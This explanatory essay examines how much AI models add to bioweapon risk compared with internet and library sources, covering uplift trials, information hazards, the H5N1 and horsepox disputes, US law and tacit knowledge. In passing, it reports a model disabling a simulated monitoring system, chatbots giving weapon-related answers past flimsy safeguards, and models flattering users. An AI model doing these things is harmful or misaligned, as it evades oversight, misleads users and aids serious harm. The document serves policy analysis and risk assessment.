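# What AI adds to the bioweapon risk of publicly available information

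## What bioweapon uplift means and why AI is compared with the internet

Bioweapon uplift is the help an AI model would give someone trying to make a biological weapon, beyond what that person could get without one. Biological weapons use microbes, viruses or toxins to hurt people. Much of the science behind them is also ordinary medicine and microbiology, and a great deal of it is in textbooks, journals and websites. So when an AI model gives a worrying answer, someone usually objects that the information was already on the internet. Evaluators, AI companies and lawmakers use the idea of uplift to judge how valid that objection is.

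A beginner who wants to know why a yeast culture has stopped growing could use a library, a search engine or an AI model. The library has a textbook chapter on the usual causes. The search engine returns hundreds of pages for the beginner to sort through, some of them wrong and some contradicting each other. With the AI model, the beginner can describe what they did and saw, get one answer fitted to that description, which may be right or wrong, and ask a follow-up question. Uplift measures any difference in how well the beginner then does with the yeast, even if all three sources draw on the same published facts.

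### The basic terms

The AI models at issue are mostly large language models (LLMs) such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and carry out tasks in language. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with such a model than with only the sources and tools evaluators assume the person would otherwise have. This baseline is usually the internet without AI tools.

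Suppose 20 of 100 beginners complete a laboratory exercise with the internet alone, and 26 of another 100 complete it with the internet and a model. The uplift is the difference, 6 percentage points. The 26 alone doesn't measure the model's effect, because most of those people would have succeeded without it. A model could answer every question correctly and still give no uplift if its users would have found the same answers just as easily by searching.

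When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described uplift as information or advice that helps malicious actors cause serious harm and that they "couldn't have received from other sources (for example, from internet search engines)". Read literally, this is narrower than what a trial measures, which also includes help that people could have found elsewhere, but more slowly or with more mistakes.

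Organisations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND, an American think tank, count any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) ties uplift studies to harmful tasks that bad actors might attempt. OpenAI has used the word for changes between versions of a model, which is a different quantity. "Uplift" also implies an improvement, whereas the statistical term "treatment effect" can be positive, zero or negative. This matters because some early uplift studies found little or no effect, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence on AI risks.

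Marginal risk is the risk with a technology minus the risk that would exist without it. It is broader than uplift, which concerns how a person performs at a task. Marginal risk concerns harm in the world, so it also depends on how many people try, what stands in their way and how bad the result would be. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for assessing it. The paper's example of an AI model that merely duplicates an existing risk is a language model that supplies biological information already on Wikipedia. Percentage increases in risk can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

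Biology is dual-use, meaning it can serve legitimate purposes or cause harm. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists faster discovery of medical treatments as a benefit and lower barriers to known or even novel biological threats as a risk. A developer therefore cannot block dangerous requests without also blocking some useful ones. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff with Fable 5, passing most biology and chemistry requests to a less capable model and acknowledging that its filters would sometimes stop harmless questions.

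The same model can also give novices and experts quite different amounts of help, because their baselines differ. A novice has little or no laboratory experience and an expert has advanced training in the relevant field, though each study draws its own line. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the judgements of 272 experts, separates the worry that AI could enable non-experts to create existing weapons from the worry that it could help experts create more novel agents. Which group gains more is still disputed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In an April 2026 statement cited in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned that frontier AI is lowering the expertise that biological misuse requires. This warning is a considered expert judgement and does not quantify the change.

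### Why the internet is the yardstick

A fair comparison sets the model against whatever the person would otherwise have used. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that people who wanted information about weapons once had to get hold of printed pamphlets or manuals and later searched the internet, and that the company expects them to query AI next. Anthropic therefore measures its models against "the most easily accessible alternative", which for now is the internet. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that studies of uplift in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks typically compare a model's outputs with what internet searches provide, sometimes without saying so.

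The comparison also grew out of a debate over whether LLMs can give bad actors any knowledge that search engines do not. Early sceptics said they could not, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed, telling a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that some steps in making a biological weapon involve knowledge that "can't be found on Google or in textbooks", according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, gave Transformer a different reply to the sceptics. He sees a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between typing a question and getting a synthesis, and searching for the pieces of information and probably failing.

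Amodei claims that some of the knowledge is missing from easily accessible sources, while Götting claims that people cannot easily assemble the knowledge that is there. Either claim could be true without the other. An uplift trial would measure the combined effect of AI supplying missing knowledge and helping people assemble available knowledge, without separating the two.

AI companies still sometimes respond to safety concerns by arguing that the information is already public. In April 2026, biosecurity experts told the *New York Times* that several chatbots had given them detailed weapon-related answers. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that the outputs reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm. The companies may well be right that the facts were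 public, but neither that nor an alarming transcript shows whether a person would have found, understood and combined those facts without the chatbot. Finding out requires comparing people who have the model with people who do not.

Comparing AI with the internet is difficult partly because the internet now includes AI. Search engines show AI-written overviews, and Transformer observes that most LLM users ask the models what they would have typed into Google three years earlier. Evaluators who want an internet baseline without AI increasingly have to construct one for their study.

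### Three cases that people confuse

Debates about AI and biological weapons often run together three situations:

- A person works from open sources, such as books, papers, websites and search engines.
- A person works from the same sources and also has help from an AI model.
- An AI system pursues a harmful course itself, with little human direction.

Uplift is the difference between what a person can do with open sources alone and what they can do with the model as well. An AI system acting largely on its own raises a separate problem, partly because of how the risk is calculated. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which analysts use historical frequencies, past cases and expert feedback to estimate the risk in a world without LLMs, then work out how much LLMs add. The procedure applies differently to loss of control, where an AI system operates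 beyond anyone's ability to direct or stop it, because there is no baseline to subtract. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* makes the same distinction between AI that worsens an existing risk and AI that creates a new one. Amodei also separated misuse from autonomy in 2023, placing misuse in the medium term and truly autonomous models in the long term, according to a partial transcript of the same hearing.

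Mixing up the cases leads to bad inferences. For example, a laboratory demonstration that a model disabled a simulated monitoring system is evidence about loss of control, but not evidence that a novice would get further toward making a bioweapon with that model than with a search engine.

The boundary is less clear than it was, however. AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal, can now operate biological design software and laboratory equipment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 had done more than a week of largely autonomous genomics research with only high-level human input. The more work a malicious person can delegate to AI, the larger the possible uplift. Someone who delegated work on that scale would still count as assisted by AI, because the harmful aim would be theirs and one could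 still ask what they would have achieved without the system.

### Why evaluators judge AI's contribution separately

The most straightforward reason to compare AI with the internet is responsibility. A developer can change, restrict or withhold its own model, but it cannot recall a textbook. If the model only repeats what a search would turn up, withholding it removes little risk. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) accordingly treats company safety frameworks as especially valuable where a model is "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

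The available controls also depend on the source of the information. A company that runs a chatbot can train it to refuse, block requests with classifiers (separate AI systems that detect misuse) and monitor accounts. OpenAI suspended the accounts of users who had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons, according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*, a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. Nobody can apply these controls to someone reading a library book. A company that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) also can't take them back or monitor how people use them, as Kapoor and colleagues point out. Screening orders for synthetic DNA can catch attackers regardless of what they have read. Policymakers who don't know which source is adding to the danger will struggle to choose among these controls.

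Effort to reduce the risk is also limited, and in a dual-use field every restriction hinders legitimate researchers to some degree. Restrictions are easier to justify where a model adds to the danger than where it repeats information already in a textbook.

Comparing AI with the internet is also more practical than estimating its absolute risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) notes that absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and evidence about them is thin. Comparisons can be meaningful even when nobody knows the absolute probabilities. Researchers can give two groups of volunteers different tools and compare the results, but they cannot run an experiment on how often biological attacks occur.

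### The case for counting total risk

Victims of an attack suffer the same harm whether the attacker learned from a journal or a chatbot. Total risk is therefore what matters to the public, and asking only what the latest product adds can obscure it. If ten models in a row each raised the chance of an attack by 2% over the level its predecessor left, every developer could call its own increase small, yet the chance would have grown by about 22%. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contains the same warning about models that each look incrementally safe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that shifting baselines could keep anyone from noticing the rise.

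Williams and colleagues also offer a legal analogy. A worker spends a career in five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause disease. Each mining company could argue that its precautions would have made no difference, because the other mines would have made the worker ill. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five companies liable.

This objection is stronger against comparisons with existing models than against comparisons with the internet. Williams and colleagues regard marginal risk as a generally sensible approach, but criticize companies that use competitors' models as the baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* likewise warns that using existing models as the baseline could let overall risk from AI grow exponentially. A fixed baseline of the internet without AI avoids this problem, since the risk added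 by all ten models in the example would be measured against it. It still leaves out the danger that existed before LLMs. Governments have to deal with that danger by other means, and a developer's uplift study does not measure it.

### From intent to harm

Even a large uplift in knowledge is not enough for an attack. A person has to want to cause mass harm, form a workable plan, obtain materials and equipment, succeed at the laboratory work and then carry out the attack, all before anyone intervenes. Information can help at several of these stages, but it supplies neither the motive nor the materials. Few people with the skills seem to have the motive. American universities award almost 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences each year, according to Transformer, yet the deadliest bioweapon attack in modern US history remains the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people.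 Some experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* see equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures as serious remaining obstacles for novices. Someone who produces a pathogen can still fail to carry out the attack. Götting told Transformer that researchers understand this last stage less well, and most evaluations focus on whether a model can guide someone through designing and producing a pathogen.

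The strength of the other barriers is contested. Many safety assessments give weight to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to write down and usually learned by doing or from colleagues. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that this reliance may create a false sense of security. Anthropic suggested in 2025 that cheaper DNA synthesis and standardised laboratory kits may also have made materials less of a barrier. If they are right, good information would help an attacker more than it used to, whether it came from a model or a library.

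## What open sources offer an attacker and where they stop

The baseline in most uplift comparisons includes textbooks, journal articles, public databases, videos and forums. Biology has a great deal of this material, and the amount keeps growing. Funders increasingly require scientists to make their data public, and universities seldom grant tenure for papers that others cannot read, as Lewis, Millett and colleagues point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018). Governments mostly favour this openness. The US government decided in 1985 that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and Germany's constitution protects freedom of research.

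It would be hard to remove only the dangerous biological information from public sources. Lewis and colleagues see no clear line between information that could only do harm and information that everyone can safely have. A discovery about how a drug works may look harmless but could help someone trying to defeat the drug, and an alarming result could prompt work on a defence. New findings also tend to build on older ones that are already public.

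### Why public facts can still be hazardous

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies these risks, and three of his categories matter most here. A data hazard can come from specific data, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard can come from a general idea even without the details, because a capable reader may be able to work those out, and because learning that something is possible can encourage people to try it. An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards a potent idea or piece of data, even one already in the open literature.

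Attention hazards are the most direct reply to the objection that the information was already public. A person who wants to cause harm has many possible methods to consider, most of them poor, so anyone who singles out the promising ones shortens the search without revealing anything new. Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples in which other people's concern about biological weapons prompted a weapons programme without supplying any technical instructions. When countries publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and went on to develop and use them in the Second World War. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme.

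Gathering scattered facts has a similar effect. Suppose that restoring an antique radio takes five facts, each published in a different place, and that a hobbyist has a 70% chance of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all five is about 17%. If someone then publishes a guide containing all five, and the hobbyist has a 70% chance of finding it, the chance of getting every fact roughly quadruples, even though the guide contains nothing new. A good explanation can help further, because the hobbyist may find a fact and not understand it.

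Lewis and colleagues describe dangerous projects as puzzles in much the same way. Information is less hazardous when many other pieces are still missing, and the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous because it saves a bad actor the most work. They suggest that highly hazardous information should add significantly to what is already widely available, which is close to the idea of marginal risk. They also warn that the hazard can grow with time, for example when a technique the information depends on is about to become much cheaper.

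How much a fact adds to the risk also depends on who is likely to use it. If the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated groups, publishing something easy to discover does little harm, since they probably know it already or soon will. But Lewis and colleagues argue that if there are many unsophisticated attackers, publishing even an easy insight can be risky, because many of them would never have thought of it. "It was already on the internet" is therefore a better answer to worries about experts than to worries about novices.

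None of this measures the size of the effect. Bostrom deliberately leaves aside how common or serious information hazards are and how they compare with the benefits of information. Secrecy can also do harm. In 2013 researchers reported a new subtype of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins seemed unable to neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence. Withholding it also kept most other laboratories from working on a treatment. When some of them later received samples, their tests contradicted the original finding about the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can make it harder to assess a risk properly.

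### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

Scientists and officials had to weigh these considerations in 2011, over two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus rarely infects people, but more than half of the 860 laboratory-confirmed human cases that Lewis and colleagues cite were fatal. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each produced altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human transmission. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects to learn how the virus might evolve.

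In October 2011 the manuscripts went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel that advises the US government. After more than five weeks, the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. It had never recommended such a restriction before, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a reprint of a 2012 article in *Nature*. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, had feared that redaction was a slippery slope, but came to support it because he thought the work was too easy to repeat. Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher also on the board, stressed that nobody could take the information back after publication.

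At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, Fouchier and Kawaoka argued that publishing their results in full would help health agencies watch wild viruses for dangerous mutations and help vaccine developers. They also clarified that the altered viruses were not necessarily lethal to ferrets. The participants, most of them academic flu researchers, sided with them.

The board met again in March to consider revised manuscripts. It unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after further revision. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the data were "not immediately enabling", saw possible benefits for surveillance and feared that withholding the results would damage international cooperation on pandemics. The minority thought Fouchier's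 data would enable misuse in the near term. They also doubted the benefits, because surveillance systems could not yet detect a highly transmissible flu virus in real time and because mutations that arise in a laboratory may differ from those that arise in nature.

Francis Collins, then the NIH director, told the board that export-control rules and freedom-of-information laws in other countries ruled out any quick way to share the details selectively, so members who would have preferred redaction had to choose between full publication and none. Osterholm complained afterwards that the presentations had been one-sided, and some observers questioned whether an NIH-managed board should judge NIH-funded research.

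The US health secretary accepted the board's advice in April, according to a notice listed in NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, free for anyone to read, according to the blog emptywheel (2012).

The board's majority and minority had read the same manuscripts and heard the same presentations, but they disagreed, mainly about how much and how soon a published paper would help someone with bad intentions. The board relied on expert judgement and had no experiment comparing what readers of a given skill level could do with and without the paper.

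### The dispute over horsepox

A similar argument followed when a team led by the Canadian virologist David Evans built a horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is harmless to humans but closely related to smallpox, which can kill. Transformer describes the work as a worrying proof of concept. Evans and his colleagues wanted to publish because they hoped the virus would lead to a safer smallpox vaccine. Evans also thought governments needed to accept that scientists could now recreate an extinct virus. Critics, including the biosecurity specialists Tom Inglesby and Gregory Koblentz, thought the need for another vaccine was too weak to justify spreading knowledge that might apply to smallpox.

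Two journals rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after the journal's committee on dual-use research judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. The journal made this decision without the public advisory process that the H5N1 papers had gone through.

Esvelt (2018) describes the episode in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* as an instructive example of an information hazard, partly because of the press coverage. Journalists spelled out what the published methods implied for many people who would never have read a virology paper. Critics' warnings contributed to that coverage. Lewis and colleagues make the general point that a public dispute over whether to release information also advertises it and reveals to bad actors which approaches experts fear most.

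### How the law treats general information

American lawmakers had already faced this problem with bombs. Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted instructions for a similar device on the internet. The Senate approved a ban on certain bomb-making instruction that June, but House and Senate negotiators dropped it, and Congress instead ordered the Attorney General to study the matter.

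The resulting report from the US Department of Justice (1997) found that anyone interested could easily obtain detailed instructions for making bombs and other weapons. A cursory search of the Library of Congress turned up at least 50 publications largely devoted to the subject. Investigators often found such literature in suspects' possession, which the department considered strong circumstantial evidence of use, though in some cases it had no hard proof. The number of bombing incidents in the United States had risen almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the department had no data on what share of that rise, if any, came from easier access to instructions, so it could not calculate what would now be called their marginal risk. It still expected the instructions to keep playing a significant role.

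The report also explained why a general ban would fail. Under the First Amendment, the government can rarely punish someone for spreading truthful information they obtained lawfully, even if the information is dangerous. It has much more freedom to punish speech that forms part of a crime, such as instructions that one conspirator gives another. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who had proposed the ban, said she did not want to stop an encyclopedia from describing explosives.

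Congress passed a revised version in 1999 as 18 U.S.C. 842(p). It covers teaching or demonstrating how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, and distributing information on the subject. Weapons of mass destruction include biological ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). The speaker commits a crime only in two circumstances:

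- The speaker intends someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence.
- The speaker gives the information to a particular person, knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime.

This law carries a maximum prison sentence of 20 years. Under it, a microbiology lecturer can publish a chapter on growing bacteria, but she could face prosecution if she emails the same chapter to a man who has told her he will use it to build a weapon for an attack. Her liability depends on what she knew or intended.

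The Supreme Court's leading case on dangerous speech, *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), allows the government to punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if it is directed at producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. The Congressional Research Service found that lower courts had rejected defences based on this rule when a defendant knowingly gave instructions for a specific offence. The statute targets this kind of instruction and does not apply to most of the open literature. It does not cover an author who writes for the general public without criminal intent and knows of no reader with a criminal plan, however useful the text might be to an attacker.

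### Know-how that the written sources leave out

Much tacit knowledge, the know-how that documents rarely capture, is the ability to notice things. An experienced baker can feel that a dough needs more water, and an experienced technician may notice that a cell culture looks unhealthy before any measurement confirms it. Some tacit knowledge is spread across a team. A laboratory may run well because one person knows the quirks of an old instrument and another remembers why last year's attempts failed, and may stop running well when either leaves.

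Two scholars have argued that the need for such knowledge limited past weapons programmes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), drew on interviews with former weapons scientists and the records of state programmes. One of her cases is the Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which was meant to produce an anthrax weapon that other Soviet institutes had already developed. The plant had written procedures and generous funding, but it still needed years and the help of experienced specialists from elsewhere to get production working. Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), reached a similar view of Soviet work and also examined a civilian case, the assembly of poliovirus from synthetic DNA at an American university in 2002. She found that the work relied on skills the laboratory had built up over many years, which a reader could not pick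 up from the published paper, though some commentators had treated it as a recipe.

The best-known example outside government is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995 with sarin, a nerve agent. The cult had money, premises, several years and members with scientific training. It tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax weapons and released material several times, but its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), attribute part of this failure to a lack of hands-on experience. According to Transformer, the sarin attack killed 14 people and could have killed far more if the cult had known better how to carry it out.

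### How much the historical record can prove

These cases show that written information was not enough for several well-funded groups, but they are a thin basis for predicting what someone could do today. Only a handful of programmes are known in any detail, and secrecy skews the sample. The United States and the Soviet Union did build working biological weapons, with large staffs and many years of effort. The FBI concluded that a single scientist at an army laboratory was responsible for the anthrax letters of 2001. If that is right, it fits the view that expertise matters, but it also means that one person with enough expertise may not need a large organisation.

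Poor organisation is a serious confounder. State programmes suffered from secrecy, political interference and rules that kept teams from talking to each other. Aum's leaders demanded loyalty and pressed ahead despite repeated accidents. A competent, well-run group with the same documents might have done better, so historians can't attribute the whole failure to missing know-how. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doesn't do so, and she regards management as a main factor in whether know-how accumulates and spreads within a programme. Aum's leaders also oversaw a chemical programme that did produce a lethal weapon, which suggests biology posed extra difficulties for the cult. However, different people ran the two programmes, and their abilities may explain some of the gap.

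The evidence is also old. Aum's programme ended in 1995, and most of the Soviet work is older. Laboratories have since replaced some delicate manual steps with standard kits and commercial services, so a skill that took months to learn in 1990 may now matter less. Brent and McKelvey make this point when they argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge.

Written methods still leave things out. In *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (2021), Errington and colleagues set out to repeat 193 experiments from prominent cancer papers. They were professional scientists doing ordinary, legal research, yet they could not design a full protocol for any of the experiments from the published paper alone and had to ask the original authors for details. A fuller paper could have included some of what was missing. Only the part that is hard to put into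 words is tacit knowledge in the strict sense, and studies rarely separate the two kinds of omission.

An attacker also needs materials and equipment. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have both the skills and the access to materials that an attack would require. Because this figure combines several barriers, it can't show how many other people lack only the knowledge.

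The historical record therefore suggests that having the documents is far from having the ability, but it gives no reliable estimate of how large the gap is for a novice now. Laboratory trials that include an internet-only group test this more directly. Whether an AI model can supply some of the missing know-how is a separate question.

### What a searcher has to do alone

Even when the information is online, someone working without AI or expert help still has much of the work to do. A beginner whose yeast has stopped growing, for example, may not know the technical term needed to find the right source. A search for "yeast not growing" brings up advice for bakers, brewers and geneticists, and the beginner has to work out which advice addresses the same problem.

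Then the beginner has to choose between sources and check them. Two pages may recommend different temperatures because one is wrong, or because they concern different strains. An expert can often tell which from experience, while a beginner may go by how confident the author sounds. Even an authoritative source can be hard to use. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in a public database and struggled to make sense of the entry. It was free and accurate, but understanding it required knowing the field's abbreviations and measures.

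Instructions that work on their own can fail when a beginner combines them. A textbook explains the principle, a paper describes one laboratory's method and a forum post suggests a shortcut, but each is written for slightly different equipment and starting conditions, and no author has checked the combination.

Diagnosing a failure is probably the hardest part to do from documents alone. The yeast may have run out of food, become too warm or picked up a contaminant, and these can look much the same to a beginner. Published papers mostly describe what worked, so the beginner has to list possible causes from a vague observation, think of a test that would tell them apart and carry it out correctly. Each wrong guess means another round of growing and waiting, and a beginner who changes two things at once may not learn which mattered.

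## How AI assistance differs from a search

An AI model can do some of the work that a beginner with only open sources has to do alone. People who believe AI adds to the danger are usually thinking of one or more of six kinds of help.

### Six kinds of help

The simplest is combining scattered sources. The user asks a question in ordinary words and gets one answer drawn from many places. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* compares this to having talked with hundreds of specialists, because the models have absorbed details scattered across papers, online forums and patents. The gain could be large. The hobbyist restoring an antique radio, with a 70% chance of finding each of five facts, had about a 17% chance of finding them all. If a model gave each fact correctly 95% of the time, the chance of getting all five right would be about 77%. But the failures would be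 harder to spot, because the hobbyist would notice a missing fact but could easily take a made-up one as true.

A model can also explain things at the user's level. A textbook is written for one kind of reader, but someone using a model can paste in a difficult paragraph, say how much biology they know and keep asking until it makes sense. Understanding the words may still not be enough to use the information. The Transformer reporter who struggled with a protein database thought Claude could have defined its abbreviations, but that using the entry would still have been exhausting. A simple explanation can also leave out something important. For example, a beginner who learns only that yeast grows well in warm conditions may overheat it.

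Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that equipment, water and staff skills differ from place to place, so people have to adapt a published method before they can use it in another laboratory. At the Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk, this took three years of experiments even after visiting specialists had filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge. Users can describe their own equipment and conditions to a model and ask for advice that fits them. But the model has only their description to go on, and beginners may leave out important details. For example, someone who doesn't know that chlorine in tap water can slow yeast down has no reason to mention the tap water.

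A model may differ most from a search engine in diagnosing a failed step. The user describes what went wrong, perhaps with a photograph, and gets a list of likely causes and ways to check them. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's article recalls showing colleagues pictures and notebook pages during a doctorate and asking them what to do next, and argues that a first-year student can now get comparable guidance from a model. Leading models have also outscored most expert virologists on a written test of such problems. But a model can't smell a culture or feel how a liquid moves. Experienced laboratory workers rely heavily on cues like these, according to Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay that draws on interviews with scientists. The beginner also still has to carry out each check correctly and wait for the result.

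A search engine mostly returns pages that match the query, whereas a model sometimes raises points the user had not thought of, such as a forgotten step, a potential problem or another approach. If the user is malicious, a promising suggestion is an attention hazard. But the suggestion may also be bad. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that Anthropic had biology experts use its model Mythos to plan a catastrophic biological agent on paper, and that one evaluator noted the model suggested steps "which would actually guarantee failure".

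Finally, AI agents can take a goal from the user and carry out computer work, such as analysing data, running specialist software or drafting a document. A search engine can find biological design software, but non-specialists often don't know what to enter or how to read the output. Richard Moulange, a researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects people to send biology questions to agents, which will run several such tools and explain the results in plain language. An agent's mistakes can be harder to catch than an error in a written answer, because the user may never look at the intermediate steps. A design that looks good on a computer may still fail in a laboratory.

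Experts already know the terms and can diagnose many failures themselves, so AI may mainly save them time. Beginners could gain more from its explanations and diagnoses, but they are less able to notice when these are wrong.

### How a model can make its users worse off

Uplift can be negative, meaning people do worse with a model than without it. The most likely cause is a confident error that a novice can't detect. Joe Torres, who worked on a laboratory trial with novices, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic's evaluators found that its models regularly made things up and tended to flatter their users. When an expert proposed an unworkable idea, the model often built on it encouragingly instead of suggesting something else.

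The web also contains many errors, but a beginner who finds two pages that disagree knows that something needs checking. A model may instead give a single fluent answer that doesn't show the disagreement. Careful users can reduce the risk of missing an error by comparing the answer with other sources or a second model, but this takes some of the time they hoped to save.

A model that is usually right can still slow a beginner down. As a made-up example, suppose it diagnoses 70% of problems correctly, each correct diagnosis saves four days, and each wrong one wastes ten. On average, the beginner loses about a fifth of a day per problem. An expert who immediately rejects two out of every three wrong answers would gain almost two days per problem from the same model.

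This result could change quickly. If the model in the example were right 80% of the time, the beginner would gain more than a day per problem. Torres noted that models released after his team's trial seem to make one kind of plausible error less often.

Refusals and monitoring also reduce the help an attacker can get from a public chatbot. Because books have neither, someone planning an attack might get less from the chatbot than from a library, or avoid the chatbot for fear of being caught. Search engines differ less from chatbots in this respect, since search companies can keep records too.

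These protections have gaps. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of an April *New York Times* report, quotes Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience comparing models' safeguards to "a flimsy wooden fence". Older versions of a model often stay available after a company has tightened the controls on newer ones. No company monitors a person who runs a downloaded model on their own computer. The help a model is capable of giving therefore differs from the help an attacker would get from its public version, and a study of one may not reveal the other.

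### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Much of the disagreement about AI and novices concerns tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people can't put into words. If that is the hardest part of making a biological weapon, a system that works mainly in words should be of limited use.

Brent and McKelvey reject this premise. They divide the know-how behind a technical project into separate abilities and argue that a model can give guidance on each in words. Know-how that has been put into words is by definition no longer tacit. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their paper, traces the idea of tacit knowledge to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote about the local understanding that buyers and sellers act on but can't fully express, and to Michael Polanyi, who argued that scientists depend on learned practices and traditions as well as explicit methods.

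Their main historical case is the Norwegian extremist Anders Breivik, who had no scientific training but learned from online sources how to build the bomb he used in 2011. Besides following instructions, he had to choose between methods and solve unexpected problems. His case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes acquire practical know-how alone, but it is a single success, and nobody knows how many others tried and gave up. It also involved chemistry, where nothing has to be kept alive. Breivik did this without an LLM, so amateurs may be able to do more with the internet alone than people who stress tacit knowledge assume, which would leave less for a model to add.

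Brent and McKelvey also questioned three models from 2024 about a laboratory test case and judged their guidance accurate, but this doesn't show what a novice could do with it.

SecureBio asked virologists to write questions about practical problems from their own lab work, then removed those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. AI models did well on the remaining questions, even though the answers were hard to find. SecureBio thinks this is because the knowledge was spread across more sources than any one expert could absorb. Jasper Götting, one of the researchers, suggested to the publication Transformer that people may call such knowledge tacit because they can't remember so many separate details without years of experience to connect them. If he is right, much of this knowledge was already public.

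Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that users who need a model's help don't know enough about the field to tell a sound set of instructions from one with a critical error. She argues that reading even flawless instructions doesn't give anyone laboratory skills or the experience to adjust for local conditions. She also objects to treating tacit knowledge as a list of tips that no one has written down yet. Some skills are unconscious, and people pass them on by working side by side, often without noticing, while other know-how belongs to a whole team. People have been predicting since the 1980s that one new technology or another would make this expertise unnecessary.

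SecureBio agrees that asking a good question about a failed experiment takes some expertise, but says that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can help a beginner reach the stage where they get stuck.

Olvera's view is closer to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's. She compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under someone experienced. But she doesn't expect the barrier to last forever. AI systems could comment on live video of someone's laboratory technique, and even the most sceptical experts she interviewed thought that general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make expertise easier to transfer. A reader who claimed to have worked with DNA commented that the essay slightly exaggerated the difficulty, and that basic coordination and first-year college science would be enough for most of the handling it described. One anonymous comment is weak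 evidence, but researchers could measure how much skill each step needs.

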